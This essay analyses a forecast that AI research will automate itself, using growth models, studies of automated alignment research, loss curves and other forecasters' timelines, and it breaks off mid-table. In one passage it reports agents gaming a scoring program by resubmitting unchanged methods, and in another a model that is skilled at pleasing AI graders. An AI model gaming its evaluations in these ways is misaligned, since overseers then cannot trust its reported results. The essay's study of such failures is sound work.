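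However, someone had to choose which test the recipe should beat. Ord's history of geometry suggests how long a field can go without making such a choice. He writes that someone could have explained the key ideas behind curved spaces and fractals to Euclid in an afternoon of drawing figures in the sand, yet nobody conceived of them for another two thousand years. Patel tells a similar story about the transformer and concludes that a persistent machine could have found it sooner. But researchers designed the transformer to beat the best existing systems at translation, so they had a score to aim at, whereas a Greek geometer had no score by which curved space would count as an improvement.

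Ord has doubts about AI research as well as mathematics. He told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he took the possibility seriously. One of his reasons was that AI research involves much more than programming and the simple experiments that AI had automated so far.

### Checking a proof and checking a training idea

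Checking a formal proof takes far less work than finding one. Nobody will read all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, but they are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Once the computer accepts the proof, people only need to confirm that the formal statement, which is short, means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.

To check an idea for training AI, a laboratory has to train something. Suppose an agent proposes a new way of filtering the training text. The laboratory trains one model with the new filter and one without, then compares them. For the early stage of training, known as pre-training, Patel would compare their loss on held-out text, which is text that neither model has trained on. For a text of *N* tokens, the loss is

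loss = −(1/*N*) × the sum of log *p*(token | all the tokens before it)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A better model gives higher probabilities and so has a lower loss.

One advantage of the loss over a proof checker is that it measures small improvements. If a filter lowers the loss slightly, the agent can build on that result step by step. A proof checker rejects a proof with a single gap and may not show how close the proof came to being correct.

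However, the comparison holds only for models of the size the laboratory trained. Laboratories try ideas on small models because large runs are expensive, but an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one. To find out, they must repeat the comparison at larger sizes. In September Patel himself talked about experiments that cost seven figures. Clever planning can reduce the number of such runs, but each one still costs money, so the argument about ability becomes one about compute.

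Scores are also noisy, because two training runs with the same recipe can give slightly different results, whereas Lean rejects a false proof however many times it is submitted. If an agent tries 150 equally good ideas and the noise follows a bell curve, the best score will on average be more than two and a half standard deviations above the true value, and the agent will report a discovery where there is none. Trying more ideas makes this error larger, unless the agent uses compute to repeat its best runs.

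AI research is verifiable in a weaker sense than formal mathematics. Patel's prediction doesn't require the two to be equally verifiable, since a laboratory can benefit from ideas that are only probably good. But he can't assume that AI will succeed at AI research as quickly as it did at mathematics.

### Who sets the goal

Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is turning vague aims into metrics. Patel answered on 24 November that good metrics already exist. Besides held-out loss, he suggested measuring how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether an AI that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. He added that the choice of demanding test matters little because learning methods are general. Researchers first used the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at predicting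 text and generating images. They first developed reasoning models on high-school mathematics and simple coding problems, and those models became useful in many other fields.

Wu had also said that good metrics depend on data, and that Patel assumed AI would simply automate the data. Patel had funded a study, which he ran with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, comparing public training datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better architectures did. The data improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. This answers Wu's objection for pre-training, but not for the practice settings that laboratories buy for later stages, where an expert in a field such as corporate finance decides what counts as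 good work. It also makes the transformer a less typical example of progress than the essay implies, because the transformer was an advance in architecture.

Patel had heard a deeper version of Wu's objection before he published the essay in November, in a discussion with John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill that he released on 11 September. Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, is chief scientist at Thinking Machines. Millidge is chief technology officer at Zyphra, which develops open-source models, and O'Neill runs model training at Baseten.

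*我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张's Chinese report on the discussion with part of the transcript, describes O'Neill's distinction between research that optimises a clear goal and open-ended science, where nobody can specify the goal beforehand. O'Neill's example of the second kind was the origin of GPT. While DeepMind was trying to reach intelligence through games, Alec Radford chose to train a model to predict the next word in a large body of text. O'Neill attributed that choice to human intuition and thought nobody knew whether AI could make a similar leap.

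Schulman recalled a feeling in OpenAI's early days that lowering the loss on text would not lead to intelligence, because the parts that matter make up such a small share of the loss that noise would drown them out. The method worked anyway. Whether Patel's best example of a checkable metric was worth optimising was therefore once an open question, and nobody could have settled it by optimising the previous metric. Patel acknowledged this difficulty during the conversation. He said that in 2014 nobody would have thought of optimising the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and suggested that an AI might not foresee the next such target.

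Millidge said that a loop without people would require the AI to propose a goal, pursue it, judge the result and propose another, and to keep doing this for a long time without going off course. Schulman expected that the last job left to people would be deciding what they actually want. He said companies need large teams for the later stages of training because someone has to judge how a model should behave in countless situations.

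Even so, none of the three men opposed Patel's forecast. Schulman thought AI research was relatively easy for AI because it involves so much code and mathematics. Millidge thought models were unlikely to keep excelling at benchmarks while failing in the real world.

Their point about goals weakens the prediction that AI will match the best human researchers more than the prediction of six years of progress in one year. O'Neill described progress in language models as a series of separate inventions, with reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) arriving as the gains from pre-training shrank. Six years of progress would probably have to include another such invention. But these inventions are rare, and a laboratory could leave them to its best people while AI did nearly everything else. The laboratory might then make very fast progress even if its AI was still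 not "as good as the best humans at AI research".

### What people see at work

Jim, the reader who asked whether Patel had a real job, may well be right about his own job. Patel estimated that information technology makes up 1% of the economy and well-scoped coding a small fraction of that, so on his view most people should not expect to see much effect from AI yet.

Epoch AI provides better evidence than Jim's comment. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This result is harder for Patel to set aside because Epoch does research on AI, although its work differs from improving models at a laboratory.

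Schulman had described the same disappointment as a cycle in which people call a new model AGI, but after a month of use it starts to seem dumb. He blamed the models' poor judgement and limited ability to check their own work, and said these weaknesses were why models that write far more code than a person had not made researchers a hundred times more productive.

OpenAI's newest model is some evidence that a system can be good at solving problems and still have poor judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. He also finds it very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. In a research laboratory, such a system would raise the metric whether or not the model it was working on improved, which is the failure Wu had in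 mind.

### Two tests from August 2026

Anthropic published two studies in August that test the argument more directly. In one, AI agents did research with a score to aim at, and in the other, models had to judge which research was worth doing.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), in small open models. Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method and write it up before seeing its results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and sent it to a separate program for scoring.

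The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A method that raised a model's score from 40% to 70% closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks. A geometric mean multiplies the shares together, so a method scored zero overall if it left even one benchmark unimproved. The program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and the researchers kept another benchmark hidden from the agents.

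The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, also supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do it. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

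The comparison favours the agents because they could learn from each result and try again, while the researchers had to submit an idea and leave it. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores for each behaviour, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this inflates it. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea scored above zero while passing the check on general abilities. The study is stronger evidence that agents can search effectively than that their ideas are better than people's.

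The search looked much like the work Patel describes. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods were variations on one approach from the literature. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. Both groups began with the same survey of human research, so this result doesn't show that research taste hardly matters. In a single run on sycophancy without the survey, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%. They could do without a person's guidance on this problem partly because people had already published so much about it.

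In a further experiment that came closer to recursive self-improvement, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model than itself. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, though people had still chosen what the audit would measure. The released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

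Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of the 39 became a reported result. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that noise would raise its score. The agents did not try hard to hide their cheating, and agents that did might have been harder to catch.

The half-hour runs are the main reason for caution about larger problems. With five agents, 150 runs of 30 minutes take about 15 hours of training time. If each run took a week, the same search would last 30 weeks. Chen and colleagues expect this to slow work on failures that appear only when a model has been working for days. They propose training AI to forecast which experiments will succeed, which would be a form of research taste.

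In the other study, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals about which the researchers felt strongly, and asked models which proposal in each pair was better. *TASTE* estimates that another human researcher would agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

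A score of 60% on 92 pairs is about 55 right answers, with a 95% margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Fable 5 was probably worse than the researchers and may have been no better than chance. The preferred answers are also only opinions, because nobody carried out the proposed research to see which project was more useful. The models may sometimes have been right when they disagreed with the researchers.

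## Whether automated research would speed itself up

If AI systems match the best human researchers by the end of 2028, as Patel predicts, they would then have to make about six years of ordinary progress in one year for the rest of his forecast to hold. That progress would also have to be enough for AI to surpass human experts in fields that have little to do with AI research.

On 24 November Patel argued from a comparison of OpenAI's models that progress in AI research spreads to other abilities, even when the AI doing the research is good at little else. He regards GPT-6 as a narrow intelligence, as GPT-3 was, but says it does basically everything far better. He expects a system like "GPT-7 or GPT-8" to be disproportionately good at machine-learning research, and he expects another advance as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-6 within a year of that system's arrival. Mowshowitz similarly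 argues that anyone who has a superhuman AI researcher can use it to build better AIs, and so will quickly have one that could automate all white-collar work.

Better AI researchers will produce more research, but that alone does not show that AI will improve quickly. How much faster it improves depends on what a laboratory gains from extra research effort when its compute is limited, and on how soon good ideas become harder to find. Two simple models illustrate this with chosen inputs, so their results are not forecasts.

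### The price of doubling the pace

In one model, a laboratory's rate of progress depends on its research effort and on the compute it has for experiments:

progress = effort^a × compute^(1−a)

Both inputs are multiples of what the laboratory would have had on its old trend. The number *a* lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means effort matters more relative to compute. If effort and compute both double, progress doubles. If compute stays on its old trend, doubling progress takes 2^(1/a) times the effort, which is 4 times at *a* = 0.5 and about 10 times at *a* = 0.3.

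The model can help test a claim about METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that this doubling understates how much AI has sped up the research itself. AI adds research labor but does not directly give Anthropic more chips or data, and every extra experiment draws on the same limited compute. Linch writes that if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, they would not have had the atomic bomb in half the time.

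Cotra, whom Linch cites, estimates that doubling the pace of overall AI progress would take about ten times the research labour. She treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. AI has sped up only the algorithms, so they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. She widens this range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain. She then assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally (*a* = 0.5), so she squares those numbers to get 4 to 9 times the labour. She raises the figure to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

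Her range of 2.5 to 3 follows if algorithms supply between half and two-thirds of ordinary progress. *My picture of the present in AI* puts their share at perhaps 60% or 80%, which would lower the range slightly, to 2.25 to 2.7. The assumption about experimental compute makes a much bigger difference.

METR was confident that training compute had not grown unusually fast, but the compute in the formula is what a laboratory uses to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that once AI had made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model of Greenblatt's in which *a* is 0.55 and concludes that AI itself accounts for less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's guess of 80%. An incentive is weaker evidence than a record of what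 Anthropic spent, but the table shows how much even a modest increase in compute for experiments would matter.

| Experimental compute, against the old trend | Effort needed to double progress, *a* = 0.5 | Effort needed to double progress, *a* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 times | 10 times |
| 1.5 times | 2.7 times | 3.9 times |
| 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |

Linch is right that doubled progress implies more than doubled effort, unless experimental compute grew as much as progress did. But Linch's stronger claim of "far more than double" holds only if experimental compute stayed fairly close to its old trend.

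Linch also suggests that a twofold speed-up this year may lead to a fourfold one, then an eightfold one. Under the formula, with compute on its old trend and *a* = 0.5, the laboratory needs 4 times its original effort for a twofold speed-up, 16 times for a fourfold one and 64 times for an eightfold one. At *a* = 0.3, it needs about 10, 100 and 1,000 times. The next doubling is therefore harder to achieve under the same assumptions that make METR's doubling so impressive.

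The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the research effort that Patel's compressed year would take. If training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, and algorithms normally supply 60% to 80% of progress, the algorithms would have to improve about seven to nine times as fast as usual to deliver six years of progress in one. At *a* = 0.5, that takes 50 to 90 times the research effort. Such a multiple isn't absurd, because a laboratory with an AI as good as its best researchers could run a great many copies of it. But the calculation assumes that a thousand copies do a thousand times the research, and it leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

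The formula also makes an optimistic assumption about compute, that a laboratory can reach any pace on the same chips if it applies enough effort. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes how compute might instead limit the pace. AI research needs compute-heavy experiments, so beyond some point a laboratory might not be able to go faster without more compute, however good its researchers were.

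Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, and Mowshowitz adds that METR had not observed strongly diminishing returns. These findings make three or four years' worth of progress in one year more believable. They are weaker evidence for six, because a laboratory running at twice its old pace may be far from the point where bottlenecks or diminishing returns set in.

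Buying more chips would help only a little in the time available. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing power faster by taking a larger share of the world's supply. Epoch AI expects that within a few years they may hold so much of that supply that their growth will depend more directly on total production. Patel's compressed year could fall at about that time.

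### When each improvement pays for the next

So far, the extra effort has come from outside the formula. In a feedback loop, better AI supplies that effort, and the other model is about whether it supplies enough.

Software efficiency is how much capability a laboratory gets from a given amount of compute, and *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that its effort grows in proportion to efficiency, since AI that is twice as efficient can do twice as much thinking on the same hardware. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before it.

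At *r* = 1 the two effects cancel out. The next doubling needs twice as much research as the last, but the AI also works twice as fast. Above 1 each doubling is quicker than the last, and below 1 each is slower. If the first doubling takes six months, the model gives these times:

| *r* | Length of the tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2 months | 38 months |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 60 months |
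| 0.7 | 87 months | 321 months |

Small differences in *r* change the timeline from a few years to a few decades. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, which would replace five years of compute growth at the fourfold annual rate Patel quoted in 2025.

Even in the fastest row, ten doublings take more than three years, but Patel allows only one. If the first doubling takes six months, all ten take about twelve months or more, however high *r* is. Patel's forecast therefore depends on a fast start as well as an accelerating loop. At *r* = 1.2, the first doubling would have to take less than two months for all ten to fit into a year.

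The first doubling could well take less than six months. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours that algorithms already become ten times as efficient each year, or twice as efficient every 3.6 months. If the first doubling took 3.6 months, ten doublings at *r* = 1.2 would take about 23 months. The first doubling should be even faster once AI matches the best researchers, because the laboratory would suddenly have far more research effort.

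The table also leaves out the compute for experiments. If a laboratory can run only a fixed number of experiments, and effort and compute matter equally, the loop accelerates only when *r* is above 2. However, more efficient algorithms may reduce the compute each experiment needs. If every doubling of efficiency also doubled the number of experiments that fit on the same chips, the threshold would go back to 1. This would happen if results from small training runs reliably carried over to large ones, but they often don't.

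### Why nobody has a good estimate of *r*

Davidson, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, says *r* is usually estimated by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of the inputs to AI research. Both rates are hard to measure.

Growth in efficiency is hard to interpret because many algorithms work better at larger scale. Davidson gives the hypothetical example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in one with 100,000 times the compute. If a laboratory discovers an algorithm and then scales up, the extra compute inflates the measured benefit. During an explosion on fixed hardware, there would be little extra compute to increase the benefit in this way.

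He illustrates the correction with another invented example. A company trains its best 2025 model with 10^25 operations and its best 2026 model with three times as many. The old algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, so the new ones look about 3.3 times as efficient. But when the company trains a model with the new algorithms and only 10^25 operations, it does as well as the old algorithms would with 2.5 × 10^25, so by this comparison the new ones are 2.5 times as efficient. Measured in doublings, the gain is about a quarter smaller, which would lower an estimate of *r* = 1.2 to 0.9.

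Davidson thinks the correction is likely to be small, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months and their compute grows little in that time. He may be right, but even a small correction matters near the threshold. He asks AI companies to publish the data that would settle the question. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the same effect as weak evidence that past algorithmic progress is a poor guide to the future. The effect could support the case for or against an explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

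The effects of algorithms and compute are hard to separate in the historical record because the two have grown together. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) studies METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI can complete. The time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In the paper's model, algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute, so a slowdown in compute also slows algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out an explosion from software alone. The model can explain the record up to 2025 without a self-sustaining loop, but it does not test whether automated researchers could create one.

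### Naam's sceptical case

Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research without people. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, and he expects extremely rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. He published his essay on 27 September, seven weeks before Patel's and more than five weeks before METR's report, so he was answering neither.

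That puts the loop at 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale where 1 is self-sustaining, so it would fall short even if the true value were four times Naam's estimate. His measure combines several kinds of diminishing returns and isn't identical to *r*, but the model above gives an idea of what such a low number would mean. At *r* = 0.2, the second doubling takes 16 times as long as the first, or eight years if the first took six months.

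Some of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI. In an October follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (2026), he notes that token use per researcher there rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If that relationship held, doubling the experiments per researcher would take about 1,200 times the tokens.

However, the number of experiments is a crude measure of research. Agents may spend many of the extra tokens designing better experiments or analysing results, and a laboratory whose chips are all busy can't run more experiments however many agents it has. The figures still show why *r* is so hard to estimate. The input to research doubled about seven times if measured in tokens, but rose by about two-thirds of a doubling if measured in experiments. The same improvement in algorithms would therefore give a value of *r* ten times higher when the input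 is measured in experiments.

Naam also cites a report from Anthropic that more powerful AI had been key to maintaining the current pace of progress. AI could be making research much easier while the remaining problems become much harder, which would look like steady progress to outsiders. Cotra similarly says that Anthropic will need more and more help from AI just to maintain the faster pace that METR found.

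Naam wrote that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR's doubling has since provided one, though it is uncertain. Epoch AI also found that three of four measures of AI capability had sped up relative to a straight trend from 2023 onward. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models. A new method can speed up progress for some time without any feedback loop, so this evidence weakens Naam's case less than it may seem to. Naam also said that his estimate was tentative, that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

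### Whether more agents mean more research

Patel's compressed year depends on a laboratory running enormous numbers of AI researchers at once. In his October essay, Naam argues that adding agents mainly helps solve many problems sooner. It helps much less with problems too hard for one agent, and the gains may stop altogether. He expects a self-sustaining loop to need repeated conceptual breakthroughs, and doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would produce them. He is extrapolating a very long way, from experiments with up to about a hundred agents to a billion, and he partly acknowledges this by listing what would change his mind.

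Salvaggio, in an essay that cites Patel's forecast, argues that copies might add little because agents with the same training tend to choose the same tasks and approaches. He compares this to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, where each pass adds noise and no new information. He also describes a study from the summer of 2026 in which agents received the research questions behind papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference, but not the papers. The agents had to design an experiment, run it and evaluate the results, and the human researchers then graded their work. The agents managed the engineering but failed at most of the rest. They used feedback poorly and continued with approaches that had clearly failed.

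A thousand agents that all persist with the same bad idea are little more useful than one. The study tested existing models, as Salvaggio concedes, whereas Patel's argument begins with systems that match the best human researchers. Such systems would presumably drop a bad idea and start again. The copies might still be too similar, since they would all have the same training, and nobody has yet measured how much that matters in systems that capable.

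Cotra's picture of the present speed-up avoids this problem. She imagines the tenfold gain in labour as each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, rather than having a team of ten people who get in one another's way. She doubts that Anthropic could have matched this by hiring any number of people. This kind of effort counts for more in the formula than effort from extra copies.

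Speed alone could produce much of the explosion Patel predicts. If the next six years of AI research consist mostly of problems that people would have solved anyway, a laboratory only has to solve them sooner. Patel seems to see it this way, since he expects AI to find plenty of "low-hanging fruit" like the transformer.

This is his best reply to the argument from diminishing returns, because it means returns have not diminished very far yet. But easy gains would support one very fast year better than a loop that keeps accelerating, since AI would use them up faster than people do. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, March 2026) similarly predicts a year or more of rapid progress at the frontier, and argues that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff.

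### What Anthropic's loss curve adds

Three weeks after Patel's essay, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the pre-training loss of Anthropic's models since 2023 as evidence of what has been driving progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories limit themselves according to pre-training loss.

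Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had come to dominate the growth in model capabilities over the past few years, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post. This is his most important statement for Patel's argument. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, a figure that outsiders had often overestimated. Kaplan thought that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run.

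If he is right, better software can achieve much of what people once thought required larger training runs. A METR staff member quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) likewise said that gains in compute efficiency appeared to be a very large part of the recent acceleration. This is good evidence for a premise that an explosion on fixed hardware would need.

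The figure of 10^26 operations is an upper limit, not a growth rate, so Anthropic's training runs could have grown several times larger while staying under it. The word "most" also allows for exceptions. Commenting on a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), another LessWrong user noted that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

Kaplan also said that compute was still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. His statement therefore does not answer the compute objection. A laboratory that trains its final model with little compute may have used far more on experiments to work out how. In the formula at the start of this argument, compute means the compute used for those experiments, and Kaplan gave no sign that Anthropic could do without it.

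Loss curves also offer evidence on whether automated research would speed itself up. In September, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI said in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026) that the data AI companies had published were not very strong evidence of imminent, self-sustaining acceleration. He suggested that pre-training teams might get an early warning if their efficiency gains started "going crazy".

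Two months later, a METR analysis of 24 November found that OpenAI's pre-training loss had been falling about four to ten times as fast since early 2026 as before, 机器之心 reports. Overall capability, as measured by the Epoch index, had not accelerated nearly as much. This may mean that further reductions in loss now add less capability, as a sceptic about returns would expect. But neither scale has natural units, and large reductions in loss could matter in ways the index doesn't measure. Capability can also rise with little change in loss. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, but reinforcement learning raised scores on Anthropic's version of the index from 127 to 142.5 and then 149.

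Kaplan wanted to help slow this process down. He wrote that, given the uncertainty about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already delayed pre-training of its next model by six weeks. Amodei had also proposed that laboratories wait a set number of days after training a frontier model before using it for AI research. A six-week wait adds little to a yearly cycle, but it would make a two-month cycle about 70% longer. Fixed waiting periods would therefore slow Patel's compressed year far more than they slow research today, provided every leading laboratory observed them.

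### From AI research to every other field

Even a year with as much progress as the last six would not necessarily produce superintelligence. Patel compares such a year to the advance from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which was enormous but, by his account, still left AI worse than people at almost everything. His prediction requires a second advance of the same size to bring AI up to the level of the best human experts in every field, or close enough that it soon overtakes them.

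He could answer that the second advance starts from a much higher point, and that AI researchers would aim it at whatever was still missing. The fact that learning methods developed for one task have repeatedly worked on others also supports his case. Salvaggio is less sure that recent gains will spread like this. Much of the improvement in code and mathematics came from training that rewards models for answers a computer can check. He argues that this improvement does not mean the same models are advancing in the other ways that self-improvement would require.

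AI would presumably do best in fields with plenty of written material and quick, reliable feedback, and worst in fields where a judgement takes years to prove right or wrong. "Every field" is a demanding standard because AI would have to meet it even in its weakest field.

Physical work may be the weakest field. The *AI 2027* group's term for AI that dominates top experts covers white-collar work, so a system could qualify without being able to perform surgery. If Patel means to include surgeons and electricians, his prediction also requires capable robots. In Patel's November debate on what to do next, Ege Erdil, who thinks an explosion before 2029 is far less likely than Kokotajlo does, expected AI in 2027 to control robots that do simple tasks such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. That would be impressive, but mistakes in surgery do far more harm than mistakes in folding laundry.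 Better algorithms could help a robot learn from fewer attempts, but someone would still have to build the robots, and they would have to practise on real objects or in simulations good enough to replace them.

Slow experiments cause a different kind of delay. AI can become a better biologist than humans without making cells grow faster, because human biologists have to wait for them too. But the wait matters if AI has to run such experiments to become better. An expert's judgement comes partly from years of watching plausible ideas fail, and many of those failures are never published. Where this experience isn't written down, AI might have to gain it by running slow experiments itself. Some people expect all general ability to depend on this kind of experience with real problems, which would spread an intelligence explosion over many workplaces and many years. Patel once wrote of a "broadly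 deployed intelligence explosion".

He now puts more weight on learning a great deal from little evidence, as in his test of working out general relativity from texts no later than 1700. An AI that passed could skip many experiments. It would also do something no physicist has done, since Einstein had two more centuries of observations, including an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers identified only in 1859. An AI could fall well short of that and still be an excellent physicist, but it would need new observations, as people do.

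Patel's new forecast depends on AI becoming able to learn on the job, the gap he knows best. In December 2025 he allowed five to ten years for solving this problem. At six times the usual pace, that becomes 10 to 20 months, even with no progress before the acceleration begins. A solution would then arrive near the end of the compressed year or some months after it. This timing fits his later description of AI as generally capable and "on track" to overtake people better than it fits superintelligence within the year.

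The calculation also assumes that work on continual learning would speed up as much as other AI research. A pre-training experiment ends when the training run does. To find out whether AI can learn a job over six months, as Patel's video editor did, a laboratory must either watch it for six months or find a quicker test that gives the same result. Patel's test with an unfamiliar video game is one candidate. Games keep score, and a laboratory can run thousands of copies at once, but they also provide clear, immediate feedback that an editor often lacks. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on the Steam store in 2027, but his median date for full automation is 2040.

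## How other researchers' forecasts compared with Patel's

Patel called his own claim wild, but others published earlier dates the same month. Several forecasters thought superintelligence could easily arrive in 2027 or early 2028, well before Patel's date of 2030. Even Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, who doubts the idea of a research explosion, gave it about a one-in-five chance of happening before 2029.

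### Replies to Patel and reactions to METR

Most of these forecasts were not replies to Patel. The AI Futures Project published its new dates on 10 November, three days before his essay. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, began a series of public lectures in Toronto at about the same time. On the day of the essay, *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) put the median date for superintelligence "perhaps" in early 2028. All three cited METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

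The direct replies to Patel came mainly from readers such as Jim and Cindy Wu, whom he answered on 24 November, and from Salvaggio's essay on the limits of self-improvement. Erdil also replied in a sense, because Patel opened the 27 November debate by saying that he and Christiano had explained why superintelligence could come soon, and asked Erdil why he thought it unlikely.

In his survey of 18 November, Mowshowitz groups Patel, the AI Futures Project and Christiano as people reconsidering their timelines after METR's report. That describes the AI Futures Project better than Patel, who had been changing his mind since the summer. Mowshowitz worries that some people are "taking this too far too fast" and now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Patel was not one of them, since he called 2027 only plausible.

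Mowshowitz's own forecast is close to Patel's. He puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to such a system by the end of 2028, about when Patel's "couple of years" ends. He warns that small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can move the date a lot. He therefore wants plans that would work if the crucial events came in 2027 and would not fail if they came later.

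These forecasters also read one another's work. On 11 November, Häggström (2026) responded to METR's report in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, quoting Cotra's view that it was the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. Six days later, in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) wrote that Christiano's interview with Patel had shortened his timelines further. But Christiano had cited METR, so its report contributed to both changes in Häggström's views. Thomas Larsen's help with Patel's essay also links Patel to the *AI 2027* group. The number of people who expected superintelligence soon is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached that view independently.

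### The AI Futures Project returns to 2027

The group behind *AI 2027* had expected a later date over the summer. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter and that better methods had made them somewhat more confident. Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than the rest of the group, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Roughly, a company reaches that point when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

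One of their new methods in August tracked how much AI speeds up software engineers. The group subtracts 1 from the speed-up, so that no help counts as zero, and estimates how long the remainder takes to double. In an invented example, if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the remainder is 0.5. After four doublings it is 8, which means engineers are nine times as fast. That takes 16 months if each doubling takes four months, but two years if each takes six. Mowshowitz distrusts precise dates because they are this sensitive to the estimated doubling time.

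In the new update, less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues all thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. They called METR's report the biggest reason for the change. They judged that AI was already speeding up progress as much as it does five months later in the *AI 2027* scenario.

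They tried several methods, which gave these dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
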